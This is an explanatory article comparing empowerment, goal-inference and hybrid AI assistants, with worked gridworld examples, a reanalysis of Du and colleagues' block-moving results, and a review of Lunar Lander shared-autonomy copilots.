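# Empowerment, goal-inference and hybrid assistants compared in simulated tasks

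## What the assistants maximise and how they are scored

In artificial intelligence, an assistance problem has two agents acting in the same environment. One is a human, or a program standing in for one, with a goal. The other is an artificial assistant that must help the human without being told what that goal is. The assistant might be a robot that clears boxes out of a corridor, a program that corrects a pilot's steering, or the second cook in a video-game kitchen.

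A goal-inference assistant watches what the human does, works out which goals are likely, and helps with those. An empowerment assistant tries to increase the human's control over what happens next without guessing the goal, on the assumption that people with more control can reach their goals themselves. A hybrid assistant uses both the human's control and some information about the task or goal. Most comparisons of the three use small simulated worlds, many of them gridworlds (boards of square cells on which agents move one cell at a time). The experimenter picks the human's goal, hides it from the assistant, and can then count how often the human reaches it.

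### A human with a hidden goal

The usual formal description is the assistance game, which *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces back to papers from 2014 and 2016. At each time step the environment is in state $s$, the human takes an action $a^H$, the assistant takes an action $a^R$, and the environment moves to a new state. Both agents receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $\theta$ determines the goal and is known only to the human. The human's policy, or rule for choosing actions, depends on the state and on $\theta$. The assistant's policy can depend only on what the assistant has seen, which in the general version is the whole history of states and both agents' actions.

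Empowerment assistants often need less information than goal-inference assistants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a version in which the human has one of $N$ possible goals and the robot chooses its action based only on the current state. The robot keeps no record of the human's earlier actions because it has no belief about the goal to update.

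### Empowerment as a channel capacity

The idea of empowerment comes from work on simulated organisms rather than assistants. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a measure that would let an agent prefer some situations to others when it had no particular task. They pointed to the board game Othello, where players benefit from mobility (the number of moves open to them), and to money and social status, which also give people more options. Their advice was "everything else being equal, keep your options open". In a companion paper of the same year, *Empowerment*, they used the measure to evolve the sensors and actuators of simulated agents. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also titled *Empowerment*, note that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

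In the work described so far, the agent maximises its own empowerment. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) studied a robot that acts to raise the human's empowerment instead, a proposal whose core they date to a 2014 paper. In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks the human's way but does not harm the robot. The human's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam. The robot has this incentive without any programmed rule about lasers, and only when the human is close enough to walk past. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested the principle directly against goal inference and with real users.

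The definition borrows from the theory of communication. Treat the environment as a channel: the agent sends a sequence of $T$ actions, written $\vec{A}_T$, and what comes out at the other end is the state $S_T$, $T$ steps later. The empowerment of state $s$ is the capacity of that channel,

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec{A}_T \mid s)} I(\vec{A}_T; S_T \mid s), \qquad I(\vec{A}_T; S_T \mid s) = H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid \vec{A}_T, s).$$

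Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in bits, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The term $H(S_T \mid s)$ is large when many different end states are possible. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known, so subtracting it removes variety due to chance or other agents. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing the action sequences.

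In a deterministic world the actions determine the end state, so the subtracted term is zero and only the entropy of the end state remains. This entropy is greatest when all the reachable end states are equally likely, so empowerment equals the logarithm of their number. On an unbounded grid where an agent can stay put or step to any of four neighbouring cells, Klyubin and colleagues get $\log_2(2n^2+2n+1)$ bits for $n$ steps.

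An example on a 5×5 grid shows what this means for an assistant. The human can stay put or step in any of four directions, but cannot leave the grid or push blocks. Only the human's final position counts.

| Where the human stands | Cells in reach after 1 step | Cells in reach after 2 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 (2.32 bits) | 13 (3.70 bits) |
| Middle of an edge | 4 (2.00 bits) | 9 (3.17 bits) |
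| Corner | 3 (1.58 bits) | 6 (2.58 bits) |
| Corner closed by two blocks | 1 (0 bits) | 1 (0 bits) |
| Same corner, one block slid one cell away | 2 (1.00 bit) | 3 (1.58 bits) |

An assistant that can slide blocks, and whose reward is the human's one-step empowerment, gains one bit by freeing the trapped human, whichever of the two blocks it moves. Because this reward ignores goals, the assistant has no reason to prefer one block even if the human's goal lies directly behind it. Clearing the other block as well adds only 0.58 bits, since the reward is the logarithm of the number of options and each further option adds less than the one before.

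The horizon $T$, which the designer has to choose, also affects the scores a good deal. On the empty board, the human can reach all 25 cells within four steps from the centre and within eight from a corner. With a horizon of eight steps, every cell of the empty board therefore scores the same $\log_2 25 = 4.64$ bits, including the centre and the corners, while the closed corner still scores zero.

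Noise lowers empowerment. If the human with two cells in reach lands in the cell they did not choose one time in ten, both cells are still reachable, but the capacity drops from 1 bit to about 0.53. An assistant can therefore raise empowerment by making the environment more predictable as well as by making more states reachable. In control tasks, steadying a machine can be the more useful kind of help.

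Empowerment also depends on what the state includes. Klyubin and colleagues put a single box on their unbounded grid and computed five-step empowerment, which is 5.93 bits far from the box. It falls as low as 5.86 bits near a box that cannot move, because the box blocks access to some cells. It rises as high as 7.79 bits near a box that the agent can both push and see, because each final arrangement of agent and box counts as a separate outcome. If the agent can push the box but cannot perceive it, this increase disappears. Du and colleagues counted the end positions of the blocks as well as that of the human in their gridworld, so their values differ from those in the table above.

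Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define empowerment using distinguishable trajectories, meaning whole sequences of states, rather than end states alone, and let the human react to each state along the way. From the centre of the empty board, two steps can produce 25 different trajectories but only 13 end cells, so the same position scores 4.64 bits on their definition and 3.70 bits on the older one.

The action sequences that achieve the maximum do not predict what anyone will do, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the maximiser "a device for scoring the state". Salge and Polani illustrate this with a cliff. An agent that values its own empowerment may like to stand where it could jump, but it will not jump, because it would have so few options at the bottom. In the simplest scheme, the agent computes the empowerment of the states its possible actions would lead to, and takes the action with the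 best result.

### Effective empowerment

Computing a maximum over all possible behaviour is expensive, and it credits the human with options that the human may never use. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, drop the maximum. Their effective empowerment is the mutual information between the human's action and a future state when human and assistant behave as they actually do:

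$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The policies of the human and the assistant are $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$. The future state $s^+$ is a random number of steps ahead, and the discount factor $\gamma < 1$ sets how far ahead it tends to be. Because the formula also adds up later time steps, the assistant has a reason to prepare situations in which the human's actions will matter, even if they matter little now. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) use a version with a fixed horizon, $I(A_{0:H-1}; S_H \mid S_0 = s)$, and set $H$ to three steps in all their experiments. They also call this quantity simply "empowerment", which can mislead readers who know the older papers.

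Effective empowerment can be much lower than the capacity over the same actions and outcomes, but never higher, because the capacity is the maximum over all possible behaviours, including the human's actual one. For example, if a human in the centre of the 5×5 board moves east with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1, their effective empowerment over one step is the entropy of that choice, 1.36 bits, against a capacity of 2.32. If they always go east from this cell, their effective empowerment falls to zero, while the capacity is still 2.32 bits. An action that never varies carries no information, so a human who always takes the same action in a given state scores zero there, even if that action takes them straight to their goal and the assistant has just cleared the way.

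This matters less if the human's goal changes between episodes and the state leaves it out. Even a perfectly decisive human then goes east in some episodes and north in others, so the mutual information is positive again. If the state includes the goal, or the goal never changes, the problem remains.

Myers and colleagues prove a connection between effective empowerment and the human's reward. Suppose the human is noisily rational with rationality parameter $\beta$ (how strongly the human favours better actions), that the rewards the human might care about are spread evenly over all states, and that every state remains reachable. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the square root of effective empowerment is then at most $\beta/e$ times the reward the human collects on average, where $e \approx 2.718$. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain level of average reward. This result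 depends mostly on the assumption that rewards are evenly spread. People tend to want a few particular things, and the theorem does not guarantee that an assistant which maximises effective empowerment will do well on any one of them.

### Updating beliefs about the goal

A goal-inference assistant starts with a goal set, the list of goals it considers possible, and a probability for each. When the human acts, it applies Bayes' rule:

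$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal}).$$

The likelihood, $P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal})$, has to come from a model of how people behave. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) uses a standard model, the noisily rational or Boltzmann human, in which the probability of a move is proportional to $\exp(\beta V)$, where $V$ is the value of the resulting position for someone with that goal. In the paper's task, $V$ rises as the human gets closer to the goal. The modelled human moves at random when $\beta = 0$ and almost always takes the best action when $\beta$ is large.

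Take the human on the 5×5 board again, with four moves to choose from. Let a step towards the goal be worth 1 and any other step 0, and set $\beta$ to about 1.95, so that $\exp(\beta) = 7$. The step towards the goal then has probability $7/(7+1+1+1) = 0.7$ and each other step has 0.1. Suppose the assistant considers two goals equally likely, one due east and one due north, and sees the human step east. The likelihoods are 0.7 and 0.1, and the eastern goal's new probability is

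$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.875.$$

A second step east raises the probability to 0.98. The method is appealing because two moves are enough for near certainty when the list of possible goals is short and the model of the human is about right.

The inference can go wrong when the goal set is misspecified, meaning that it omits the human's true goal. The probabilities always add up to 1 over the listed goals, so if the true goal is an unlisted one to the east, the first step east still leads the assistant to assign a probability of 0.875 to a goal the human does not have. Errors in the model of the human have a similar effect. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which studies a robot helping to build one of two Tetris shapes, stresses that the robot's next belief depends on the human's entire policy as well as on the observed action, since the policy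 determines how likely that action was under each goal. The same block placement can therefore be strong evidence from one builder and no evidence from another.

Liu and colleagues' robot uses the probabilities to pick the most likely goal, then plans the rest of the work around it. A more cautious design judges each possible action by how much it would help under every goal on the list.

### The simplest hybrid

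Du and colleagues train their assistants by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They add the human's empowerment to whatever reward the assistant already has:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}.$$

The coefficient $c_{\text{emp}} \geq 0$ sets how much task reward one bit of empowerment is worth. Suppose the assistant can choose between an action that brings 0.5 of task reward and leaves the human with 1 bit, and another that brings 0.2 and leaves the human with 2 bits. The totals are $0.5 + c_{\text{emp}}$ and $0.2 + 2c_{\text{emp}}$, so the second action has the higher total when the coefficient exceeds 0.3. The coefficient has no natural value because it depends on the scale of the task reward and on how the designer measures empowerment. A value tuned for one environment is a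 poor guide to the right value for another.

The sum is a hybrid only if $R_{\text{original}}$ contains information about what the human wants. If that term rewards success at the task, the assistant uses both this information and empowerment. If it only rewards a robot for avoiding collisions, the result is an empowerment assistant that also avoids collisions. Other rules for combining the two approaches are possible, such as inferring the goal by default and switching to empowerment when the human gets stuck.

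### Scores and reference points

Experimenters score all the designs by what the human achieves rather than by any of these training objectives, because an assistant can increase the human's empowerment without bringing the human any closer to the goal.

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of trials in which the human reaches the goal before time runs out. Many experiments also report the mean number of steps to the goal. Du and colleagues exclude failed trials from that mean, which is reasonable but can make a more successful assistant look slower. If an assistant succeeds in 50 easy trials in 2 steps each and fails in 50 hard ones, its mean is 2. An assistant that matches it on the easy trials and also succeeds in the hard ones, in 8 steps each, has a mean of 5.

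Tasks with no single end point, such as a cooking game that runs until time is up, are scored by total reward. Reward scales differ between environments, so these totals cannot be compared across them. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose assistant helps to build houses, report the percentage of the house completed, the number of building actions the human had to take, and the percentage that the assistant built. The number of human actions is useful because a capable human may well finish without help, and the assistant's contribution is then the effort it saves. Studies with real people can also ask for their opinions. Liu and colleagues timed the work and asked participants which robot they preferred.

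An assistant's score is hard to interpret without baselines. One baseline is the oracle, an assistant that is told the true goal. Its score shows roughly how much an assistant could gain from knowing that goal. Liu and colleagues' oracle, for example, learns the participant's next target as soon as the participant picks it. The other baseline is the human with no assistant, and an assistant that scores below it is doing harm.

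Some experiments use an assistant that acts at random instead. Myers and colleagues include one as a baseline, and Yang and colleagues use a uniformly random assistant to represent "no assistance". A random assistant is not quite equivalent to having no assistant. If blocks have walled the human in, a random assistant will eventually move one and open a way out, while a human left alone stays trapped. On an open board, the random assistant may put a block in the human's path. Beating a random assistant is therefore harder in some layouts than in others, and an assistant that does worse than a random one would usually have been more helpful if it had learned nothing.

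## A gridworld where the assistant moves blocks

Du and colleagues made the first direct comparison of an empowerment assistant with a goal-inference assistant, testing both on a small grid. A simulated human tries to reach a goal cell, and some of the other cells hold blocks too heavy for the human to move. The assistant can slide a block into any adjacent open cell. It can observe the human and the blocks but not the goal. A trial fails if the human has not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

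The human is greedy. It steps towards the goal whenever such a step is open and otherwise waits. It does not plan detours, and its movements are the only evidence it gives of its goal.

The main results cover two starting layouts. In the corner layout, the human starts in a random corner, closed in by two blocks. In the centre layout, the human starts in the middle of the grid with a block on each of its four sides. Du and colleagues picked these positions because empowerment is highest at the centre of the grid and lowest in the corners. They trapped the human because a trapped human needs help most. They ran 100 trials with random goals for each type of assistant.

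### The assistants

To score a position, the empowerment assistant samples 1,000 trajectories, counts the distinct end states and takes the logarithm. It assumes only that the human can move into any adjacent free cell. The score depends on how many different places the human can end up in, not on how many routes are open. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that operates four doors. Opening a door that is too small for the person does not increase the person's empowerment, and neither does opening a second door to a place the person can already reach.

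Sampling gives a good count of reachable cells over short horizons but undercounts them over long ones. On the 5×5 board of the previous section, a human in one corner needs eight steps to reach the opposite corner, and only 70 of the 390,625 eight-step action sequences end there. A sample of 1,000 random sequences includes one of these about 16% of the time, so the assistant usually treats that cell as unreachable. This error can be useful because an exact count at a horizon of eight steps gives every cell of the empty board the same score, while the sampled count still tends to favour the centre over the corners.

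Du and colleagues varied the size of the goal-inference assistant's goal set and whether it included the true goal. The small set had two goals, and the large set had every cell on the grid. They used an oracle as the reference point.

### Results

Du and colleagues also ran the task with their variance proxy, a substitute for empowerment that takes less computation and that they needed for later experiments with real people. The table gives the share of successful trials and, in brackets, the mean number of steps the human took in those trials.

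| Assistant | Human in corner | Human in centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, small set with the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, small set without the true goal | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, large set with the true goal | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Goal inference, large set without the true goal | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
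| Variance proxy | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
| Oracle | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

When the goal set is short and correct, goal inference is the best method because it never fails and comes closest to the oracle's speed. With a wrong or very long goal set, it fails in about half of the centre trials, while the empowerment assistant succeeds every time.

The two rows for the large set are odd because their figures are identical, and because a set that contains every cell cannot be missing the true goal. Either Du and colleagues removed one cell from the set and it made no difference, or the table lists the same results twice. In both cases, the table has three distinct tests of goal inference rather than four.

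The empowerment assistant is slower because its reward is the same whichever of the four blocks it clears first. A greedy human whose goal lies due west waits until the western block moves. If the assistant clears one side per step in random order, it clears the western block at step 2.5 on average, whereas the oracle clears it on the first step. This delay explains part of the 2.9-step gap between the two assistants.

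### How a block stays on the goal

According to Du and colleagues, goal inference fails when the assistant is wrong or unsure about the goal and slides a block on top of it. The human walks up to the block and waits, and the trial stalls.

The 5×5 board shows how this can happen. The human is in the centre with blocks on all four sides, and its goal is the cell diagonally northeast. The assistant opens the eastern side by sliding that block one cell north, onto the goal. The human steps east and is now directly south of the goal. The assistant learns from this step that the goal is probably to the east, but many cells are. No open step would now bring the human closer to the goal, so the human waits.

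The assistant then updates its probabilities on the waiting. Suppose it considers waiting equally likely, with some probability $w$, whatever the goal is. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(g \mid \text{wait}) = \frac{w \, P(g)}{\sum_{g'} w \, P(g')} = P(g),$$

so the probabilities stay as they were. The board has not changed either. If the assistant's best move was to leave the blocks alone, because the way to the goals it thought likely was already clear, then that is still its best move. The human goes on waiting, and the same thing happens at every step until the time runs out.

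This loop depends on the assistant treating waiting as uninformative, which a better model of the human would not do. People whose goal is in an open cell tend to walk to it, so a person who stands still next to a block may well want what is underneath. Suppose the assistant gives the covered cell a probability of 0.1 and an open cell 0.9, and expects the human to wait with probability 0.7 if the goal is covered and 0.1 if it is open. One wait raises the covered cell's probability from 0.1 to 0.44, and a second raises it to 0.84, at which point the assistant would move the block.

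A better model of the human helps only if the assistant's goal set includes the true goal. A missing goal has a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it. The failures with the large set, which includes the true goal, therefore look like a fault in how this assistant interpreted behaviour or acted on its beliefs. The failures with the small set are harder to repair because that set omits the true goal.

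The empowerment assistant gets out of the same position. The human below the covered goal can stay put or move to three neighbouring cells, which gives an empowerment score of 2 bits over one step. Sliding the block off the goal opens a fourth neighbouring cell and raises the score to 2.32 bits. The assistant makes this move without knowing that the cell is the goal. Du and colleagues suggest that a goal-inference assistant could switch to empowerment at this point, but they have not tested this. On their project page, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues say the empowerment assistant succeeds because blocking the human would reduce the human's empowerment. That is true of cells within the assistant's horizon. A block on a more distant goal doesn't affect the score at first, but it lowers the score once the human has walked far enough towards the goal to bring the block within the horizon.

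The centre layout probably produces more failures than the corner layout because more goals lie next to the blocks. With four blocks around the centre of the 5×5 board, 8 of the 20 open cells are one slide away from a block, compared with 3 of 22 in the corner layout. Du and colleagues' failure rates with the large set are consistent with this, at 50% for the centre layout and 10% for the corner layout.

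### How the assistant used its probabilities

Du and colleagues do not state whether their goal-inference assistant acted only on the most likely goal or weighed each action by its value under every goal in the set. One reviewer asked exactly how this baseline worked, but *Human-Centric Reward Design* (Du, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, gives essentially the same description. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which repeats the task with up to ten blocks, adds only that the baseline has access to a model of the world.

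The choice of rule could change the results a great deal. Suppose the assistant gives goal A a probability of 0.6 and goal B 0.4, and that sliding a block onto B would save a human who wants A one step but leave a human who wants B stuck until the 1,000-step limit. An assistant that acts on the most likely goal slides the block onto B. An assistant that weighs both goals puts the block somewhere else, because the expected saving is 0.6 steps and the expected loss is nearly 400.

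When every cell is in the goal set, the blocks always cover possible goals, but the assistant can still move them. Once the human has stopped moving, sliding each of the four blocks aside in turn takes only a few steps, while waiting can take hundreds. An assistant that planned ahead to minimise the expected number of steps, with a sensible model of the human's waiting, should rarely fail a trial because a block is covering the goal. The 50% success rate suggests that the baseline acted on the most likely goal, planned only a short way ahead, or ignored the evidence in the human's waiting. The result is therefore weak evidence that goal inference in general fails with large goal sets.

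The 55% success rate with the small, wrong set does not depend on the rule in this way. If the true goal has a probability of zero, covering it has an expected loss of zero, so an assistant that weighs every listed goal has no more reason to avoid covering it than one that acts on the likeliest. This is the stronger result against goal inference, but it is an extreme case because the assistant had only two candidates and both were wrong. An assistant that kept even a small probability for "some other cell" would have had a reason to uncover the goal.

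### Checking the numbers

In the centre layout, goal inference with the large set failed in half of the trials. The step counts leave out failed trials, which makes it look more than twice as fast as empowerment (2.27 steps versus 4.8).

One correction is to count each failure as 1,000 steps, the point at which the trial ended. The next table does this and adds 95% confidence intervals for the success rates, using Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions. It combines the two identical rows for the large set.

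| Assistant | Corner: success, 95% interval | Corner: mean steps, failures as 1,000 | Centre: success, 95% interval | Centre: mean steps, failures as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, small set with the true goal | 96–100% | 4.35 | 96–100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, small set without the true goal | 85–96% | 84.1 | 45–64% | 451.8 |
| Goal inference, large set | 83–94% | 103.9 | 40–60% | 501.1 |
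| Empowerment | 96–100% | 5.24 | 96–100% | 4.8 |
| Variance proxy | 95–100% | 18.7 | 96–100% | 6.71 |
| Oracle | 96–100% | 4.1 | 96–100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference with the large set now averages about 501 steps in the centre, against 4.8 for empowerment. This gap comes almost entirely from the time limit; with a limit of 100 steps, goal inference would have averaged about 51. The ranking of the two assistants depends much less on the limit. Empowerment has the lower average as long as a failure counts for more than about 7 steps in the centre, or about 13 in the corner.

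The fairest comparison of speed is between assistants that never failed. In the centre, the human took 2.57 steps with goal inference and a short, correct set, and 4.8 with empowerment, or 87% more. In the corner, the figures were 4.35 and 5.24, or 20% more. The extra steps come from ignoring the goal when it is easy to infer. Du and colleagues report no spread for the step counts, so small differences, such as 4.35 against the oracle's 4.1, may be due to chance.

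One hundred trials are enough to distinguish the success rates that matter most. The smallest gap between empowerment and a failing version of goal inference is 100% against 92%, in the corner. If the two were equally reliable, a gap that large would occur in fewer than 1 in 100 such experiments. The trials cannot distinguish 50% from 55%, or 90% from 92%, so they do not show whether a long goal set is worse than a wrong one. They also cannot distinguish the proxy's 99% from 100%.

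These intervals reflect only the random choice of goals on these two layouts. In the centre layout, the human and the blocks start in the same cells every time, so many of the 100 trials must have repeated the same problem. More trials would narrow the intervals but would not show how the assistants perform on other boards.

### The variance proxy

Counting end states works on a grid, but in a continuous world almost every trajectory ends in a slightly different state, so the count is meaningless. Du and colleagues needed a measure that a computer could calculate quickly while a person played a game. Their variance proxy runs $N$ trajectories of $T$ random actions each from the current state and returns the variance of the end states. The assistant receives this variance as its reward in place of empowerment.

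The proxy adapts a shortcut from Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), in which a simulated agent restructures its surroundings. The shortcut samples action sequences and counts the distinct end states. It is meant for deterministic worlds, where an action sequence always leads to the same result.

Replacing the count with a variance changes what the assistant prefers, because variance measures how spread out the end states are rather than how many there are. On a line of five cells numbered 0 to 4, the variance of the human's final position is 2 if all five cells are equally likely, and 4 if only cells 0 and 4 are possible and equally likely. The proxy is therefore higher in the second situation, although the human has two options (1 bit) instead of five (2.32 bits).

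The proxy also cannot tell control from chance. The variance of the end state has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(S_T) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S_T \mid \vec{A}_T]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(S_T \mid \vec{A}_T)\big].$$

The first part is the variation that comes from choosing different actions, and the second is the noise that remains when the actions are fixed. Empowerment subtracts the uncertainty due to noise, but the proxy adds it to the score. Du and colleagues therefore assume that noise is the same in every state and small compared with the effect of the actions. Equal noise adds the same amount to every score, so it does not change which state scores highest.

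A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper described a case where this assumption fails. A wheelchair is supposed to empower its user, who wants to cross a street. Using the pedestrian crossing almost certainly gets the user to the other side. Jaywalking has more varied end states, so the proxy may favour it. Du and colleagues agreed that noise that differs between states would mislead the proxy, and they added the assumption to the paper.

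Reviewers also asked how the proxy compares with real empowerment, which the results table partly shows. With the proxy, the human nearly always reached the goal but took 40% more steps than with empowerment in the centre and 68% more in the corner. Du and colleagues attributed the 1% of failures to the proxy's inaccuracy, which occasionally led the assistant to block the goal, much as the goal-inference assistant did. In their reply to the reviewers, they compared this 1% with an 18% failure rate for goal inference. No single row of the table has the 18% rate, so it may be an average over a wider range of layouts.

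Du and colleagues also compared the proxy with empowerment on a simulated pendulum, for which the correct empowerment values are known. They found that both are highest when the pendulum is upright and fairly low when it has too little energy to swing over the top. They only wanted the proxy to rise and fall in the same places as empowerment, and did not try to match the values.

Neither test provides much evidence about noise. In the gridworld, as Du and colleagues describe it, nothing happens by chance once the human and the assistant have chosen their moves, so it cannot show what the proxy does when some states are noisier than others. The meta-review that recommended accepting their paper listed this assumption and the simplicity of the test environments as limitations.

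### Goals inside a tunnel

Another reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper pointed out that in its environments, making more states reachable also directly raises the chance of reaching the goal, and asked whether other environments would be harder. In the gridworld, the human's only obstacles are blocks, and the goal is a cell like any other. Each block the assistant moves aside brings more cells within reach, so an assistant that keeps making room for the human will eventually clear a way to the goal, wherever it is.

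Du and colleagues replied that empowerment alone is not a general solution to assistance, and gave the example of a goal inside a tunnel. A person must give up some empowerment to reach it, because a tunnel offers fewer places to go than open ground.

Whether the assistant would get in the way depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose the human is standing on open ground in front of a dead-end tunnel one cell wide, with the goal at the far end. If the tunnel is open, the human can stay put or move to any of four neighbouring cells, so their one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits. A block in the entrance reduces this to 2 bits, so an assistant that considers only the human's present position leaves the tunnel open. At the far end, however, the human can only stay or turn back, which gives 1 bit. An assistant that adds up empowerment over many future steps counts 2 bits per step while the human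 waits outside a blocked tunnel, but only 1 bit per step once the human has reached the end and stays there. Over a long enough horizon, blocking the tunnel gives the higher total.

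## Lunar Lander with and without an empowerment bonus

In the video game Lunar Lander, the human and the assistant steer the same spacecraft, whereas in the block-moving task they act on different things. Because they share the controls, the assistant can also take them away from the human. This setup is called shared autonomy, with the human as pilot and the assistant as copilot.

The player has to land between two flags, using a main engine that slows the fall and two side thrusters that steer. Each action combines a steering setting (left, right or off) with a main engine setting (on or off), giving six possible actions. The game runs at 50 steps per second for at most 1,000 steps (20 seconds), and ends early if the lander crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest. The flags are placed at random in each game, and only the pilot can see them. A copilot can learn to fly well by itself,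 but it has to infer the landing site from the pilot's behaviour.

### When the copilot overrides the pilot

The empowerment experiment is based on a copilot that Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) built in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The copilot learns an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The state includes the lander's position, speed and tilt, and the action the pilot is currently requesting. The copilot receives a large reward when the lander comes down between the flags and a large penalty when it crashes or leaves the screen. It also receives a running penalty for speed and tilt, because fast or tilted flight is dangerous wherever the pilot wants to land.

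A copilot that always took its own best action would leave the pilot with little to do. It would also make the pilot worse, because people steer by watching what their own commands do. Reddy and colleagues therefore let the copilot override only actions that are much worse than the best one. An action is acceptable if

$$Q(s,a) - Q_{\min} \;\geq\; (1-\alpha)\,(Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}),$$

where $Q_{\max}$ and $Q_{\min}$ are the values of the best and worst actions in that state. From the acceptable actions, the copilot executes the one that shares the most settings with the pilot's request.

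Suppose the best action is worth 10 and the worst −10, and that $\alpha = 0.6$, the value Reddy and colleagues used with human players. The copilot then accepts any action worth at least −2. If the pilot requests the left thruster with the engine off, and this is worth −1, the copilot executes it despite much better alternatives. If it is worth −4, the copilot substitutes a similar action, such as the left thruster with the engine on, which adds braking but keeps the pilot's chosen direction. The copilot always executes the pilot's request when $\alpha = 1$. With $\alpha = 0$, it always takes the highest-valued action and uses the request only to infer the landing site.

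### Four simulated pilots

Most of the tests used simulated pilots. Reddy and colleagues trained a program that could see the flags and then degraded it in two ways. The Laggy pilot repeats its previous action with probability 0.85, so each action lasts nearly seven steps on average, which imitates slow reactions. The Noisy pilot acts at random with probability 0.3, like a person who sometimes presses the wrong key. They also added two simpler pilots. The Sensor pilot uses the side thrusters to move towards the landing site but never fires the main engine, and the Noop pilot does nothing.

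| Pilot | Alone: landed | Alone: crashed | With copilot: landed | With copilot: crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noop | – | – | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| Sensor | 0% | 100% | 6.0% | 65.0% |
| Laggy | 15% | 75% | 28.7% | 18.6% |
| Noisy | 15% | 70% | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Undegraded program | 72% | 3% | – | – |

The copilot is much better at preventing crashes than at producing successful landings. With the Noop pilot, which gives it no information about the site, about 82% of games end in neither, because the lander stays in the air until time runs out or settles in the wrong place. With the Laggy and Noisy pilots, crashes fall by more than 50 percentage points, but successful landings rise by only 9 to 14. Much of the remaining difficulty is therefore in getting to the right place, which depends on knowing the pilot's goal.

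### Giving the copilot an estimate of the landing site

Reddy and colleagues tested this directly by replacing the pilot's raw action in the copilot's input with an explicit estimate of the landing site. One method, Bayesian goal inference, used a noisily rational model of the pilot and a known set of possible sites. The other trained a neural network to predict the site from the pilot's past actions, which requires the set of sites but no model of the pilot.

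Both kinds of estimate improved on the raw action when the Laggy pilot flew, and the Bayesian one was the best of the three. The size of the advantage depended on $\alpha$. Reddy and colleagues attribute the Bayesian result to the Laggy pilot behaving much like an optimal one, which lets a model that assumes near-optimal behaviour recover the site accurately. They advise using a model of the pilot when an approximately correct one exists. In a blog post about the same work, *Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning*, Reddy (2018) is more cautious about the learned predictor and reports that it helped only under certain conditions.

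This test favoured goal inference because the list of sites was correct and the simulated pilot fitted the model. The short, correct goal set gave goal inference a similar advantage in the block-moving task. Even so, the result shows that stronger goal-inference assistants are available for this game than a copilot that relies only on the pilot's raw actions.

### Two copilots that both infer the goal

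Du and colleagues adopted the game, the simulated pilots and the general design of the copilot, and trained copilots with two different rewards. Both reward a landing between the flags, and one adds the variance bonus, which is computed from the lander's final positions in ten random simulated trajectories from each state. Both copilots receive the pilot's last 20 actions, or 0.4 seconds of play, but not the location of the flags.

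This experiment compares implicit goal inference with and without an empowerment bonus. The copilot earns reward for landing between flags it cannot see, and only the pilot's commands give it information about where they are. If the pilot keeps pushing right, the flags are probably on the right, so a copilot that drifts right in response will collect the landing reward more often. Training strengthens that response, and the copilot learns to infer the goal without a list of goals or any stored probabilities. Du and colleagues write that reinforcement learning will "implicitly attempt to infer the goal" in this setting, and add that doing so is very hard. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, also use the label implicit goal inference for copilots that learn by reinforcement to correct a person's commands.

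The copilot without the bonus is therefore an implicit goal-inference assistant, and the copilot with the bonus is a hybrid. A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues made this point and asked why the reward included landing if the method ignores goals. Du and colleagues agreed that the copilot implicitly infers the landing site from the recent actions, though without an explicit set of candidates. They explained that the landing reward is necessary because a copilot that pursues only the bonus may never land.

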